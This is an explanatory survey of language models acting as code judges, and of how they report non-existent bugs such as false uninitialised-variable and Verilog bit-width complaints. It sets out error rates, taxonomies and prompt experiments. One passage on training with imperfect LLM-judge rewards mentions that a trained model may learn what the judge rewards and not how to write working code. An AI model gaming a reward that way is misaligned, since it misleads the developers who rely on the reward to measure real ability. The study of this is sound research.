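# Non-existent errors reported by LLM judges of code, and the prompt lists meant to prevent them

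## How a language model judges code, and the two ways it can be wrong

An LLM judge of code is a large language model (LLM) asked to decide whether code is correct. LLMs are the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software teams use these judges to review code changes, researchers use them to score programs that other models wrote, and AI developers use them to decide the rewards when training models.

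Language models that judge code approve some faulty programs and reject some correct ones, sometimes explaining in detail a bug that isn't there. For example, a judge may complain that a program reads a variable before giving it a value, when an earlier line does give it one. Some prompt writers respond by adding a list of complaints the judge must not make.

### What goes in and what comes out

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, define a judge as a function with four inputs and three outputs. The inputs are:

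- the type of evaluation (score one item, compare two, rank several)
- the criteria, such as correctness or readability
- the item itself
- optionally a reference, for instance a solution known to work

The outputs are a result and, optionally, an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

A model judging correctness usually gets one program, one criterion and no reference (a correct version to compare the program with). Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, left the reference out on purpose because a reviewer of new code doesn't have one, although it would have helped the models substantially. Their prompt gave the judge a description of a function, its signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and a candidate program, and asked for a rating of 0 or 1 and a rationale.

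Other studies ask the judge for more or less than that. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses three versions of one prompt. The shortest asks only for YES or NO, the next adds a brief explanation, and the longest asks for a verdict, then (if the answer was NO) a justification that refers to particular lines, then corrected code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests judges on circuit designs in Verilog, a hardware description language. Its judges return a verdict of correct, buggy or abstain, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not assume that syntactically valid code is functionally correct," which is sensible, though if anything it encourages rejection.

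These judges read a program and predict whether it does what the requirement asks. Most of their appeal is that they don't have to run it. The usual way to check a program is to run it against tests, but someone has to write the tests and set up a machine that can run the code. He and colleagues point out that good tests are hard to construct for some tasks, such as web scraping or training an AI model. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of how to train models that verify code, describes self-contained runnable programs with test cases as scarce even in datasets from programming competitions. In hardware, a review by an LLM takes far fewer resources than a simulation or a formal sign-off.

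People can also review code without tests, but they are slow and expensive. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it takes. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, written for OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that coding systems also quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly check.

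### Oracles and the two error rates

Measuring a judge's mistakes requires comparing its answers with those of a second source, which software engineers call an oracle. An oracle can be a test suite, a simulator or an expert.

An oracle can be wrong. Crupi and colleagues checked the tests in the CoderEval benchmark before using it. An empty function passed the tests for 9 of the 230 Java problems, and a function that only returned a fixed value, such as null or zero, passed for another 17. A judge that correctly rejected one of these functions would have been marked wrong. Mahmud found the opposite fault in six circuits that were labelled buggy even though their logic matched the reference. They failed only because of how the simulator handled timing and start-up. Both studies dropped the affected items from their main analysis.

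With an oracle in hand, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | right | false rejection |
| Program is faulty | false approval | right |

Each error has its own rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

- The false-rejection rate is the number of false rejections divided by the number of correct programs.
- The false-approval rate is the number of false approvals divided by the number of faulty programs.

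A judge can get a false-approval rate of zero by rejecting every program, or a false-rejection rate of zero by approving every program, so neither rate is a reliable measure on its own.

Studies differ in how they count answers that give no clear verdict. Mahmud counts abstentions and unreadable output as wrong when computing accuracy. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), which repeats Jin and Chen's experiment with newer models, leaves such answers out of the rates. The choice can matter a lot for a weak judge. One small model in Crupi and colleagues' study gave no valid verdict on 22% of the Python functions.

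### A right verdict can rest on an error that isn't there

The table scores only the judge's verdicts. The judge also gives a reason for each verdict, and the claims in that reason can be true or false whether or not the verdict is correct. A non-existent error is a false claim that the code contains a specific defect. Such errors are expected in false rejections, since the code has no real defect to name, but they also occur with correct verdicts.

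Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give an example with a use-after-free bug, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then goes on using it. Their program evicts an entry from a cache in three steps:

1. It calls a function that removes the entry's key from an index. This function releases no memory.
2. It lowers a counter of how many users the entry still has.
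3. If the counter reaches zero, it releases the entry's name and the entry itself, and then passes the name to a logging function. This last use is the bug.

The model correctly reported a use-after-free but explained it wrongly. According to its explanation, the function in step 1 releases the entry, so step 2 already uses released memory. An out-of-date comment in the code suggested the same thing. A developer who trusted the explanation would patch step 2, which is correct, and could leave the logging call unfixed.

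Mahmud describes a similar case in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a circuit with a faulty reset, but the defect they cited was legal code, and neither mentioned the reset. Both verdicts count as correct, so a count of wrong verdicts will miss some non-existent errors, which can be found only by reading the judge's reasons. Mahmud also points out that a judge that rejects nearly everything will reject most faulty programs, whether or not it understands what is wrong with them. A low false-approval rate can therefore partly reflect a habit of rejecting.

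### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

In writing about code review and bug-finding tools, a false positive is a report of a problem that does not exist. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) both use the term this way in studying static analysers, which scan code for likely bugs without running it.

Crupi and colleagues use "false positive" in the opposite sense, to mean a program that fails its tests but that the judge calls correct. Jin and Chen follow the same convention, so they report their main finding, that judges reject a lot of correct code, as a high false *negative* rate. *SLMJury* (2026), on small models as judges, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026), on training with unreliable rewards, also follow it. In *Rate or Fate?*, a false positive is a wrong solution that earns a reward.

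A "positive" is whatever a test is looking for. A judge of code can be looking for correct programs or for faulty ones, and either choice is valid. Mahmud treats "buggy" as the positive class, while Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive class. When a judge rejects a correct program, the error is therefore a false positive in Mahmud's appendix and a false negative in Jin and Chen's tables. The two papers came out in the same year and ask nearly the same question, but their "false positive" figures count opposite errors, so anyone who compares those figures directly will get the comparison backwards.

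From here on, "false positive" means a reported error that does not exist. When a source uses the term for a faulty program that the judge approved, its figures are labeled "false approvals" instead.

### Why a modest false-rejection rate swamps a reviewer

The false-rejection rate measures how often a judge rejects correct programs. A developer who receives a rejection can't tell from that rate alone how likely the rejection is to be wrong, because the likelihood also depends on how much of the incoming code is faulty.

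Let *r* be the false-rejection rate, *a* the false-approval rate and *p* the share of programs that are faulty. Correct programs make up 1 − *p* of the total, and the judge rejects a fraction *r* of them. Faulty programs make up *p*, and the judge rejects a fraction 1 − *a* of them. So:

share of rejections that are wrong = *r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*]

In each column, a hypothetical judge whose error rates are both 10% checks 1,000 programs. The columns differ only in how many of the programs are faulty.

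| | 50 of 1,000 faulty | 500 of 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs the judge rejects | 95 | 50 |
| Faulty programs the judge rejects | 45 | 450 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 68% | 10% |

The judge's accuracy is 90% in both columns, but in the first, about two in three rejections are false alarms. Catching more bugs would barely help. With a false-approval rate of zero, the judge would reject all 50 faulty programs, but 95 of its 145 rejections would still be wrong. Lowering the false-rejection rate would help more, though in this example it has to fall below about 4.7% before a rejection is more likely right than wrong.

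The right-hand column matters because many benchmarks have a similar mix of faulty and correct code. Mahmud's pairs every faulty circuit with a correct one. A judge can do respectably on such a benchmark, yet many of its rejections can be wrong in a project where most submissions are correct. Farrag ran this calculation with measured rates for prompts that ask for an explanation and a fix. With 10% of programs faulty, about 35% of rejections would be of correct code, and with 30% faulty, about 12%. Those figures use labels that Farrag corrected by checking disputed programs against their requirements. Without all of those corrections, they are 59% and 27%.

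The judge's approvals look much more reliable. In the left-hand column it approves 860 programs, of which 5 are faulty, so about 0.6% of approved programs have a fault, compared with 5% of all programs. A team could reasonably use such a judge to decide what to skip and still be unable to let it block changes.

### Where the harm falls

Invented issues affect developers first. *ConceptRM* (2026), on alert fatigue in LLM code review, lists them as a typical failure of these systems and notes that they often sound authoritative. Junior developers may accept them blindly, and senior developers have to work to disprove them. Mahmud worries that repeated false alarms will lead engineers to ignore all warnings, including true ones. For conventional static analysers, *Beyond Benchmarks* suggests that toolmakers publish a false-positive rate for each rule so that users can switch off the worst ones,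 which would partly solve the problem. An LLM judge has no separate rules to switch off, and the nearest equivalent is a line in its prompt telling it not to make a certain complaint.

A judge's errors also shift benchmark scores. If the true share of correct answers is *θ*, a judge with false rejection rate *r* and false approval rate *a* gives an expected score of (1 − *r*)*θ* + *a*(1 − *θ*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with 30% false approvals and 10% false rejections. It overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above. A model that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a 40-point gap between them would shrink to 24.

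If the two rates are known, subtracting *a* from the score and dividing by 1 − *a* − *r* reverses the error. In practice, someone has to estimate the rates from a sample that people have labelled, and the estimates are never exact. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead.

The third harm is to models that learn from the verdicts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3 8B, on short Python problems. The reward came from real tests in some runs and, in others, from an LLM judge that predicted whether each test would pass. They scored the model with real tests on problems it had not trained on. The score started at 0.487 and peaked at 0.900 when the reward came from real tests, 0.871 with a larger judge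 and 0.704 with a smaller one. In the run with the smaller judge, the judge's reward kept rising while the score on real tests fell. The model may have learned what the judge rewards instead of how to write working code, but Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and they ran each judge only once.

The same team also randomly flipped the real test results for whole groups of attempts at once. At a rate of 20%, the average score dropped by less than one point, although the uncertainty was larger than that. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) suggests why such results may understate the harm from real verifiers' errors. Random errors change from one attempt to the next and average out over training, while a real test suite's errors stay with the same task and reward the same wrong code each time. An LLM judge that misreads a rule of the programming language will probably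 misread it again on the next attempt, which would make many of its errors persistent.

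## What counts as a non-existent error: the uninitialised variable and other cases

The complaint "The variable `sum` is uninitialised" is useful to study because it names one variable and one fault, and anyone who can see all the relevant code can check it. The same complaint can be a correct report of a serious bug, a mistake or a guess, depending on the language and the surrounding code.

An uninitialised variable is one that a program reads before giving it a value. In C, the variable may then hold whatever was left in that piece of memory, so the program can work on one machine and fail on another.

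### What a judge has to show

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis*, give a formal definition. For a variable *v*, let *d*(*v*) be its declaration, *i*(*v*) an assignment to it and *u*(*v*) a use of it. The program has the bug if:

*d*(*v*) < *u*(*v*), and there is no *i*(*v*) such that *d*(*v*) < *i*(*v*) < *u*(*v*)

Here "<" means "happens earlier when the program runs", which can differ from the order of the lines in the code. A variable can be uninitialised even when the line just above the read assigns it, because that line may be in a branch the program skips. An assignment in another file can also initialise the variable, as long as it runs before the read.

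To prove that a variable is read uninitialised, a judge needs to find only one path that the program can actually take from the declaration to the read without assigning the variable. Disproving this is harder, because it requires showing that every possible path to the read contains an assignment. Compilers and other tools can do part of this check automatically.

### The same complaint about four pieces of code

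In this C function, the complaint is true:

```c
int total(const int *prices, int n) {
    int sum;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += prices[i];
    return sum;
}
```

The line `sum += prices[i]` reads `sum` before adding to it, but on the first pass `sum` has no value. Writing `int sum = 0;` fixes the bug.

The next example is in Java. It looks just as bare, but here the complaint is false:

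```java
class Visits {
    private int count;
    int next() { count++; return count; }
}
```

`count` is a field, a variable that belongs to an object, and Java sets numeric fields to 0 when it creates the object. C also sets variables to 0 if they are declared `static` or outside any function. Java doesn't give local variables a default value, but its compiler rejects any code that might read one before assigning it. A Java program that compiles therefore can't contain the bug in the first example.

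The complaint can also be false because a called function supplies the value:

```c
int a, b;
if (sscanf(text, "%d.%d", &a, &b) == 2)
    return a + b;
```

`sscanf` is a standard C function that extracts values from text. It receives the addresses of `a` and `b`, stores numbers there and returns how many it stored. The addition runs only if it stored both. Li and colleagues discuss a longer version with four numbers and list which variables are guaranteed to be set for each return value: none for 0, the first for 1, the first two for 2, and so on. The complaint is false only because the code checks the return value. A loop can also assign the values, for instance by filling a whole array before a later line reads from it.

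Sometimes the code shown doesn't settle the matter:

```c
int level;
read_level(&level);
return level;
```

Everything depends on `read_level`. Suppose its definition, in some other file, is this:

```c
int read_level(int *out) {
    if (sensor_is_off())
        return -1;
    *out = measure();
    return 0;
}
```

When the sensor is off, the function returns early without giving `level` a value, so the complaint is true. The complaint would be false if the function always assigned `*out` before returning. A judge that sees only the first three lines should answer that it can't tell and name the function it needs to see.

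Li and colleagues found a real bug of this form in the Linux kernel. A function called `p9pdu_readf` can return early without filling in an error code, which its caller then uses without checking. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with a prompt that let it request missing definitions. It requested the definition of `p9pdu_readf` before answering, but not that of `sscanf`, which is so common that the model had already learned how it behaves.

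### A false alarm from a conventional tool

False alarms about initialisation are older than LLM judges. UBITect, a conventional static analyser, produced about 140,000 uninitialised-variable warnings for the Linux kernel, most of them false. It has a slower second stage that works out which paths are possible, but that stage ran out of time or memory on about 40% of the warnings. Li and colleagues built LLift, which passes these unresolved warnings to GPT-4.

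One leftover warning concerned an array called `pages` in code from a tape driver. The code does the following:

1. It sets aside memory for an array of pointers, without filling it.
2. It calls a function that fills the array from the start and returns the number of entries it filled, `res`.
3. If `res` is lower than expected, the code jumps to a clean-up section. There a loop runs *j* from 0 to `res` − 1 and reads `pages[j]` each time.

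UBITect warned that the loop might read an uninitialised entry. The warning was false, because the loop stops at the last entry that the function filled. UBITect did not connect the loop's limit with the function's return value. GPT-4 did, and correctly concluded that the loop reads only initialised entries.

Here a language model removed a false alarm, but the same study shows that the model could easily create them too. Li and colleagues picked 40 of the leftover warnings, 27 harmless and 13 about real bugs, and added the parts of their procedure step by step.

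| What GPT-4 received | False alarms (of 27) | Real bugs found (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request to check for such bugs | 15 | 2 |
| Plus examples of how checks on return values matter | 14 | 5 |
| Plus function definitions on request | 22 | 6 |
| Plus the work split into two conversations | 5 | 6 |
| Plus a recheck of its answers against a list of rules | 2 | 13 |

With a plain request, GPT-4 did worse than chance on both groups. Giving it more code alone increased the false alarms, which fell only when the model had to find the condition under which the variable is read in one conversation and analyse the called function in another. The sample is small and the model dates from 2023, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often current judges make this mistake. But they suggest that a judge is more reliable when it has to trace the path in separate steps.

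On a larger random sample of about 1,000 leftovers, the full system reported 26 bugs, of which 13 were real. Of the 13 false alarms, four came from missed conditions in the calling code and five from information that UBITect hadn't passed on. Another arose because GPT-4 mixed up two variables that had the same name but belonged to different functions. Telling the model to keep such variables apart didn't seem to work, so the team suggested automatically giving every variable a unique name before passing the code to the model.

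### Default values and starting values in feedback to students

Some of the clearest invented complaints about initialisation come from studies of programming courses, because the programs are short and teachers know what each should do. Azaiz, Kiesler and Strickroth (2024), in *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4*, asked GPT-4 Turbo for feedback on 55 homework submissions from a Java course in Munich, three times for each. One exercise was to build a queue, a list that returns items in the order they were added. The students' classes had fields that relied on Java's default values, and the feedback often reported the missing explicit initialisation as an error, the same mistake as the complaint about `count` in the Java example above.

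The other exercise was to print the odd numbers from 1 to 10 and then "Boom!". A correct solution might contain this loop:

```java
int i = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    if (i % 2 == 1) System.out.println(i);
    i++;
}
```

The program prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. GPT-4 Turbo reported a "Logical error" in one submission that started its counter at 0, and said that the counter should begin at 1. In the same feedback it acknowledged that starting at 0 "would still produce the same correct sequence". The variable has a value here, and the complaint is that the value is wrong. That requires a different check, namely whether another starting value would change the output.

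In *Open, Small, Rigmarole*, Azaiz, Kiesler and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the same submissions with Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It too reported non-existent faults in the counter's starting value. It also suggested changing the loop condition from `x < 10` to `x <= 10`, or the reverse, though both give the same output when the program prints only odd numbers. And it reported missing semicolons directly after `if` or `while`, where adding one would usually break the program.

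GPT-4 Turbo mixed sound and unsound corrections in 40% of its 165 feedback texts, but never produced a text in which everything was false. In 38% of Llama's texts, every error correction was false, although the other suggestions were sound. In a further 14%, nothing was right. Both studies used the same prompt, which included the instruction to "find all kinds of errors, including logical ones". That wording implies that there are errors to find, although several variations of the prompt tried in the GPT-4 study made no significant difference.

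Students can't always spot an invented fault. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, showed ten first-year students a correct Python program with feedback from GPT-4 Turbo describing problems the program didn't have. Six of the ten believed the feedback. Three of nine did so for a second program, which was faulty but not in the way the feedback claimed. Many of the students who judged the feedback correctly had run the code, while some who believed it said it just seemed "perfect". The samples were tiny, but the students knew the code might or might not contain errors, and they had as much time as they wanted.

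### Two published lists of what judges get wrong

Initialisation is only one subject of false complaints. Two studies have sorted the mistakes of code judges more broadly.

Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, built a judge that first analyses a program step by step and then turns the analysis into a yes or no. They read through cases where the verdict was wrong and found three patterns:

- In 52.83% of cases, the judge got the logic of the code wrong, for example by describing behaviour that the code doesn't have.
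- In 26.42%, it got the requirements of the task wrong.
- In 20.75%, it demanded error handling, such as checks for invalid input, that the task often didn't need.

The paper doesn't separate false rejections from false approvals, so the figures aren't a breakdown of non-existent errors. It also reports 600 cases, which can't produce these percentages. They fit 28, 14 and 11 cases out of 53, so the sample was probably much smaller.

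Jin and Chen looked only at false rejections, which makes their list more useful here. They collected 4,190 of them from five models and assigned each to one of twelve categories by the main reason the judge gave.

| Main reason given | False rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error: the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 2,018 | 48.2% |
| Added requirement: the code breaks a rule that the task never stated | 589 | 14.1% |
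| Boundary error: for example, `<` should be `<=` | 553 | 13.2% |
| Misread specification: the judge misunderstood the task | 492 | 11.7% |
| The other eight categories together | 538 | 12.8% |

The eight smaller categories cover extreme edge cases, assumed input types, imagined runtime errors, performance, readability, numerical precision, vague descriptions and everything else. Complaints about performance, readability and precision were rare. When these judges rejected correct code, they nearly always claimed that it would do the wrong thing.

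"Logic error" was the reason each of the five models gave most often, but it is also the least informative. Jin and Chen describe it as a broad claim, often made without a testable counterexample. Such a complaint might come from misreading the code, the task or both.

Neither list has a category for uninitialised variables, mistaken beliefs about a programming language, or code that the judge couldn't see. This may be because Jin and Chen used short, self-contained Python functions, and Python programs rarely declare a variable without giving it a value. A similar count for C or Java, or for changes to a large project, could be quite different.

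### Six kinds of false complaint

Combining these lists with the cases above gives six kinds of non-existent error. The questions in the table are meant to be answered in order, and the first "no" determines the kind. If every answer is "yes", the complaint is true.

| Question | If the answer is "no" | Closest categories in Jin and Chen's list |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code do what the complaint says it does? | Code misread | boundary error, much of logic error |
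| Do the rules of the language give that code the effect claimed? | Language rule misapplied | none |
| Is the complaint true whatever the unseen code does? | Unseen context assumed missing | none |
| If the complaint predicts a crash, does any input cause one? | Runtime failure imagined | imagined runtime error |
| Would a fix change the output, or anything else that the task sets a rule for? | Efficiency or style treated as correctness | performance, readability |
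| Does the task ask for that change? | Requirement invented | added requirement, misread specification, assumed type, edge cases, precision |

Tong and Zhang give an example in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as the judge, misreads the code. The task is to find the largest number in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value. The program counts how often each number occurs, then goes through the numbers from largest to smallest and returns the first one that passes the test `d[i] >= i`, where `d[i]` is the count of `i`. The judge objected that the program "does not consider the frequency of the integer", but that test compares each integer's frequency with its value.

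When a judge makes a **language rule error**, it describes the code correctly but is wrong about what the language does with it. The complaint about Java's default values is one example. GPT-4 Turbo also told students that a `remove` method failed to dispose of the removed object, although Java reclaims unused memory automatically. Llama recommended checking that an `int` was not null, although an `int` in Java can never be null. The judges in Mahmud's study that rejected a faulty circuit because of code that the language allows probably made this kind of mistake too. Rereading the program won't expose the mistake, so someone has to look up the rule or test it.

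**Unseen context assumed missing.** A judge that sees only the three lines with `read_level` and calls `level` uninitialised is assuming that the function doesn't assign it. The assumption may be right, but the judge has no basis for reporting it as a finding. The same applies when a judge reports that a function doesn't exist or that nobody checks an input, when the definition or the check may be in another file. One of LLift's 13 false alarms was of this kind because it depended on values set outside the function that GPT-4 was analysing.

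**An imagined runtime failure** is a crash that the judge predicts but no input produces, such as a loop running past the end of a list. The claim can be tested by asking the judge for an input that causes the crash and running the program on it. A related mistake is to predict the wrong error for code that does crash. GPT-4 Turbo found a real fault in one student's `toArray` method but predicted an out-of-bounds error, when the code actually failed because it tried to use an object that didn't exist.

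A complaint about efficiency or style can be accurate, but it becomes a false complaint when a judge uses it as a reason to call the program incorrect. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez mention feedback that objects to a `while` loop where a `for` loop would do, and they count it separately from feedback about problems that don't exist. Tong and Zhang guard against the false complaint in another version of their judge, which gives each program a score. It deducts 50 points out of 100 for a logical error but none for inefficient code or missing exception handling.

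An inefficient solution can be incorrect, though, if the task requires efficiency. In one exercise that Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez used, students must count the ones in a sorted list of zeros and ones, using the sorting to save time. A solution that ignores the sorting counts as wrong even if it returns the right number.

**Invented requirement.** The judge is right about the code and the language, but its fix would change what the program does in a way nobody asked for. Llama's corrections to the students' queues included exceptions, which stop a program with an error message, although the exercise didn't allow them. Jin and Chen distinguish added requirements from misread ones. Asking the judge to quote the sentence that the code violates can separate the two, because a judge that misread a requirement can quote a sentence, though it means something else, while a judge that added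 one has nothing to quote.

The same complaint can be a different kind of error depending on why it is wrong. "The variable is uninitialised" is a misreading if an earlier line assigns the value, a mistake about the language if the variable is a Java field, and an assumption about unseen code if the value comes from a function in another file. The complaint about the counter that starts at 0 is a matter of style if the judge accepts that the output is correct, as GPT-4 Turbo did, but a misreading if the judge claims that the output would be wrong.

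### When the right answer is unclear

All this assumes that the program is either correct or faulty, and some cases don't fit. The most common is probably an input that the task doesn't mention. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the program crashes on an empty list. The crash is real and a fix would change the result, so whether it counts as an error depends on the last question in the table, which the task doesn't settle. One reader will assume that empty lists never occur, and another will expect any competent programmer to handle them.

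Jin and Chen's list would probably class a rejection over the empty list under extreme edge cases, and so as the judge's error. But they also concede that a reference solution may follow only one of several valid readings of a task, so their figures may penalise a judge for another reasonable reading. Tong and Zhang also say only that error handling is unnecessary "in many cases". A comment about the empty list could be useful to a developer, though it works better as a question about the task than as a reason to reject the code. A benchmark that forces a yes or no can't record that difference.

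Uninitialised data in C can make even the reference answer doubtful. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) began with about 1,000 small C programs with verdicts from CBMC, a tool that checks programs by mathematical reasoning. When they read the models' answers, they found that some supposed mistakes were debatable. Some programs used uninitialised variables, and others behaved differently depending on the compiler, the system or the reading of the C standard. For others, the verdict depended on settings the models never saw. The team removed all such programs, which left 179 with a clear answer.

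Their next benchmark drew on programs from a competition for verification tools. These programs often need a function that stands for "any value at all", and the prompt tells the model to imagine it like this (here for whole numbers):

```c
int __VERIFIER_nondet_int() { int val; return val; }
```

The function declares `val` and returns it without assigning it a value, which is a textbook case of the bug by Li and colleagues' definition. In the benchmark this is intentional, because an unassigned variable could hold any value. For the tasks on memory safety, which concern how a program reserves, uses and releases memory, the prompt also includes the words "reading uninitialised memory is considered okay" and repeats the point in its closing instructions. A judge that rejected one of these programs over an uninitialised variable could be right about the C code but still answer the prompt's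 question incorrectly.

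## How often judges reject correct code

In circuit design, most judges reject correct work far more often than they approve faulty work. In November 2026, Mahmud had 12 models judge 114 pairs of circuits, each pair made up of a correct version and a faulty one. Together, the models rejected correct circuits 325 times and approved faulty ones 59 times. The best models made few mistakes of either kind, while the worst rejected more than half of the correct circuits.

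### The circuits and the judges

Engineers use Verilog to describe circuits as text, which they can simulate and then turn into hardware. A module describes one circuit or part of one. Each of Mahmud's pairs contains two modules with the same written specification, inputs and outputs. In simulation, one module passes the specification's tests and the other fails them. The faulty module is a language model's failed attempt at the task in 97 pairs, and engineers planted the fault by hand in the other 17. The modules are short, with a median of 22 lines and a maximum of 134.

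A judge sees the specification and one module at a time, and can't run anything. Each model gives 228 verdicts. Every specification appears once with a correct module and once with a faulty one, so a judge gains nothing by guessing from the specification alone.

| Judge | Correct modules rejected (of 114) | Faulty modules approved (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 (1.8%) | 4 (3.5%) |
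| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 2 (1.8%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 (5.3%) | 1 (0.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 (11.4%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 (13.2%) | 0 (0.0%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 (14.9%) | 2 (1.8%) |
| o4-mini | 18 (15.8%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 (28.9%) | 4 (3.5%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 (38.6%) | 4 (3.5%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 (41.2%) | 30 (26.3%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61 (53.5%) | 3 (2.6%) |
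| GPT-4.1 | 67 (58.8%) | 2 (1.8%) |

Eleven of the twelve judges miss at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, so they differ in how much correct code they reject. The twelfth, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for 30 of the 59 false approvals. Among the other eleven, false rejections outnumber false approvals by nearly ten to one. The imbalance also appears outside hardware. In Farrag's Python experiment, false rejections ranged from 10.6% to 16.0% depending on the prompt, while false approvals were around 1%.

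The weaker judges' stated confidence doesn't help identify their mistakes. Gemma 4 reported full confidence in 224 of its 228 verdicts, and 48 of the 228 were wrong. Models that reason at length before answering gave more realistic confidence figures.

The oracle can still be wrong after an audit. All 12 judges rejected one module that it labelled correct, and they were right. The module's specification includes a Karnaugh map, a grid that gives the required output for each combination of inputs. For one combination the required output is 1, but the module outputs 0, and the tests didn't catch the error. So 12 of the 325 rejections counted as false were correct, and Claude Haiku 5.5 made one false rejection, not two. Mahmud reports the problem but keeps the module in the totals.

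How often judges miss bugs depends on where the faulty modules come from. Many benchmarks create bugs automatically, by changing one symbol in correct code. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both real and automatic bugs, the 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 judgments and the automatic one in only 9 of 504. Testing with automatic bugs alone would therefore have understated how often the judges miss real bugs. The models rejected the correct versions about equally often in both runs (22% and 21%).

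### A rule about widths

One correct module that Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected contains code equivalent to this, repeated for *i* from 0 to 3:

```verilog
wire [7:0] temp [0:3];
assign temp[i] = mul_b[i] ? mul_a << i : 'd0;
```

`mul_a` and `mul_b` are 4-bit numbers, and each `temp[i]` has 8 bits. The code prepares a multiplication the way people do it on paper. If bit *i* of `mul_b` is 1, it shifts `mul_a` left by *i* places, and otherwise it uses 0. The four results add up to the product.

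The model claimed, with a stated confidence of 0.98, that the shift cuts its result off at 4 bits because `mul_a` has only 4. If `mul_a` is 1011 in binary (11) and *i* is 3, the correct result is 01011000 (88). If the model were right, the shift would keep only 1000 (8), and the circuit would multiply wrongly.

Verilog doesn't work out widths that way. Desfrene, Corradi and colleagues, in *A mechanised, bidirectional type system for bit-width determination in SystemVerilog*, describe the official procedure as two passes over an expression:

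1. The first pass goes from the parts to the whole. A shift gets the width of the value it shifts, here 4 bits. A choice between two values (the `? :` in the code) gets the width of the wider one.
2. The second pass starts at the assignment. It takes the width of the left side or of the right side, whichever is larger, and passes that width back down through the choice and the shift to `mul_a`.

The left side has 8 bits, so Verilog pads `mul_a` with zeros to at least 8 bits before shifting it, and no bit is lost. The constant `'d0` alone would also have prevented the loss. According to *VL2014 EXPRESSION SIZING INTRO*, part of the documentation for the Verilog toolkit VL, a constant written without a width counts as an ordinary integer, which has at least 32 bits. The conditional expression containing `'d0` therefore has at least 32 bits, regardless of the left side.

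The judge's complaint is a language rule error that people also make. Desfrene and colleagues call the width rules "complex and widely misunderstood" and mention an established online tutorial that teaches the wrong rule. A model could have learned the error from texts like that, though nobody has traced it.

### Three recurring causes

Mahmud read the rejections and found three causes that kept coming back: misapplied Verilog rules, invented requirements and what the paper calls "dialect purism". A count for five of the judges (both versions of Claude Haiku 5.5, the two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 mini) covers 86 false rejections:

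- 38 concern what the code does under Verilog's rules, such as the width of a shift. This group also includes misjudged state encodings and port sizes, and the five rejections of the mislabelled module.
- 30 rest mainly on requirements that the specification doesn't state, for example that an output must arrive one clock cycle later or that a reset must follow a certain convention.
- 15 mostly object to the dialect. SystemVerilog, the successor to Verilog, allows constructs that the older language did not, and the judges called them errors.
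- In the last 3, the judge's own explanation contradicts its verdict.

GPT-4.1 mini accounted for 61 of the 86 cases, so the shares mostly reflect one weak judge. They still fill a gap in Jin and Chen's Python list, which had no category for mistaken beliefs about the language. Hardware code has more language rules for a judge to get wrong, and longer modules with several interacting blocks received the most rejections.

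### Verdict first or reason first

Under the standard prompt, the judge had to give its verdict first, then its confidence, then its reason. Mahmud then tried a version that both put the reason first and instructed the judge to trace signals, operators and timing step by step before deciding. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 86.0% for GPT-4.1, from 71.9% to 83.8% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 78.9% to 90.4% for Gemma 4. For the other nine models, the changes in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

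To find out which change was responsible, Mahmud tested the three models that had improved with each change separately. This gives four versions of the prompt. The last three columns show how often each model rejected correct modules.

| Prompt | Mean accuracy | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 73.5% | 58.8% | 53.5% | 38.6% |
| Verdict first, told to trace | 72.2% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 34.2% |
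| Reason first | 81.4% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 27.2% |
| Reason first, told to trace | 86.7% | 19.3% | 18.4% | 15.8% |

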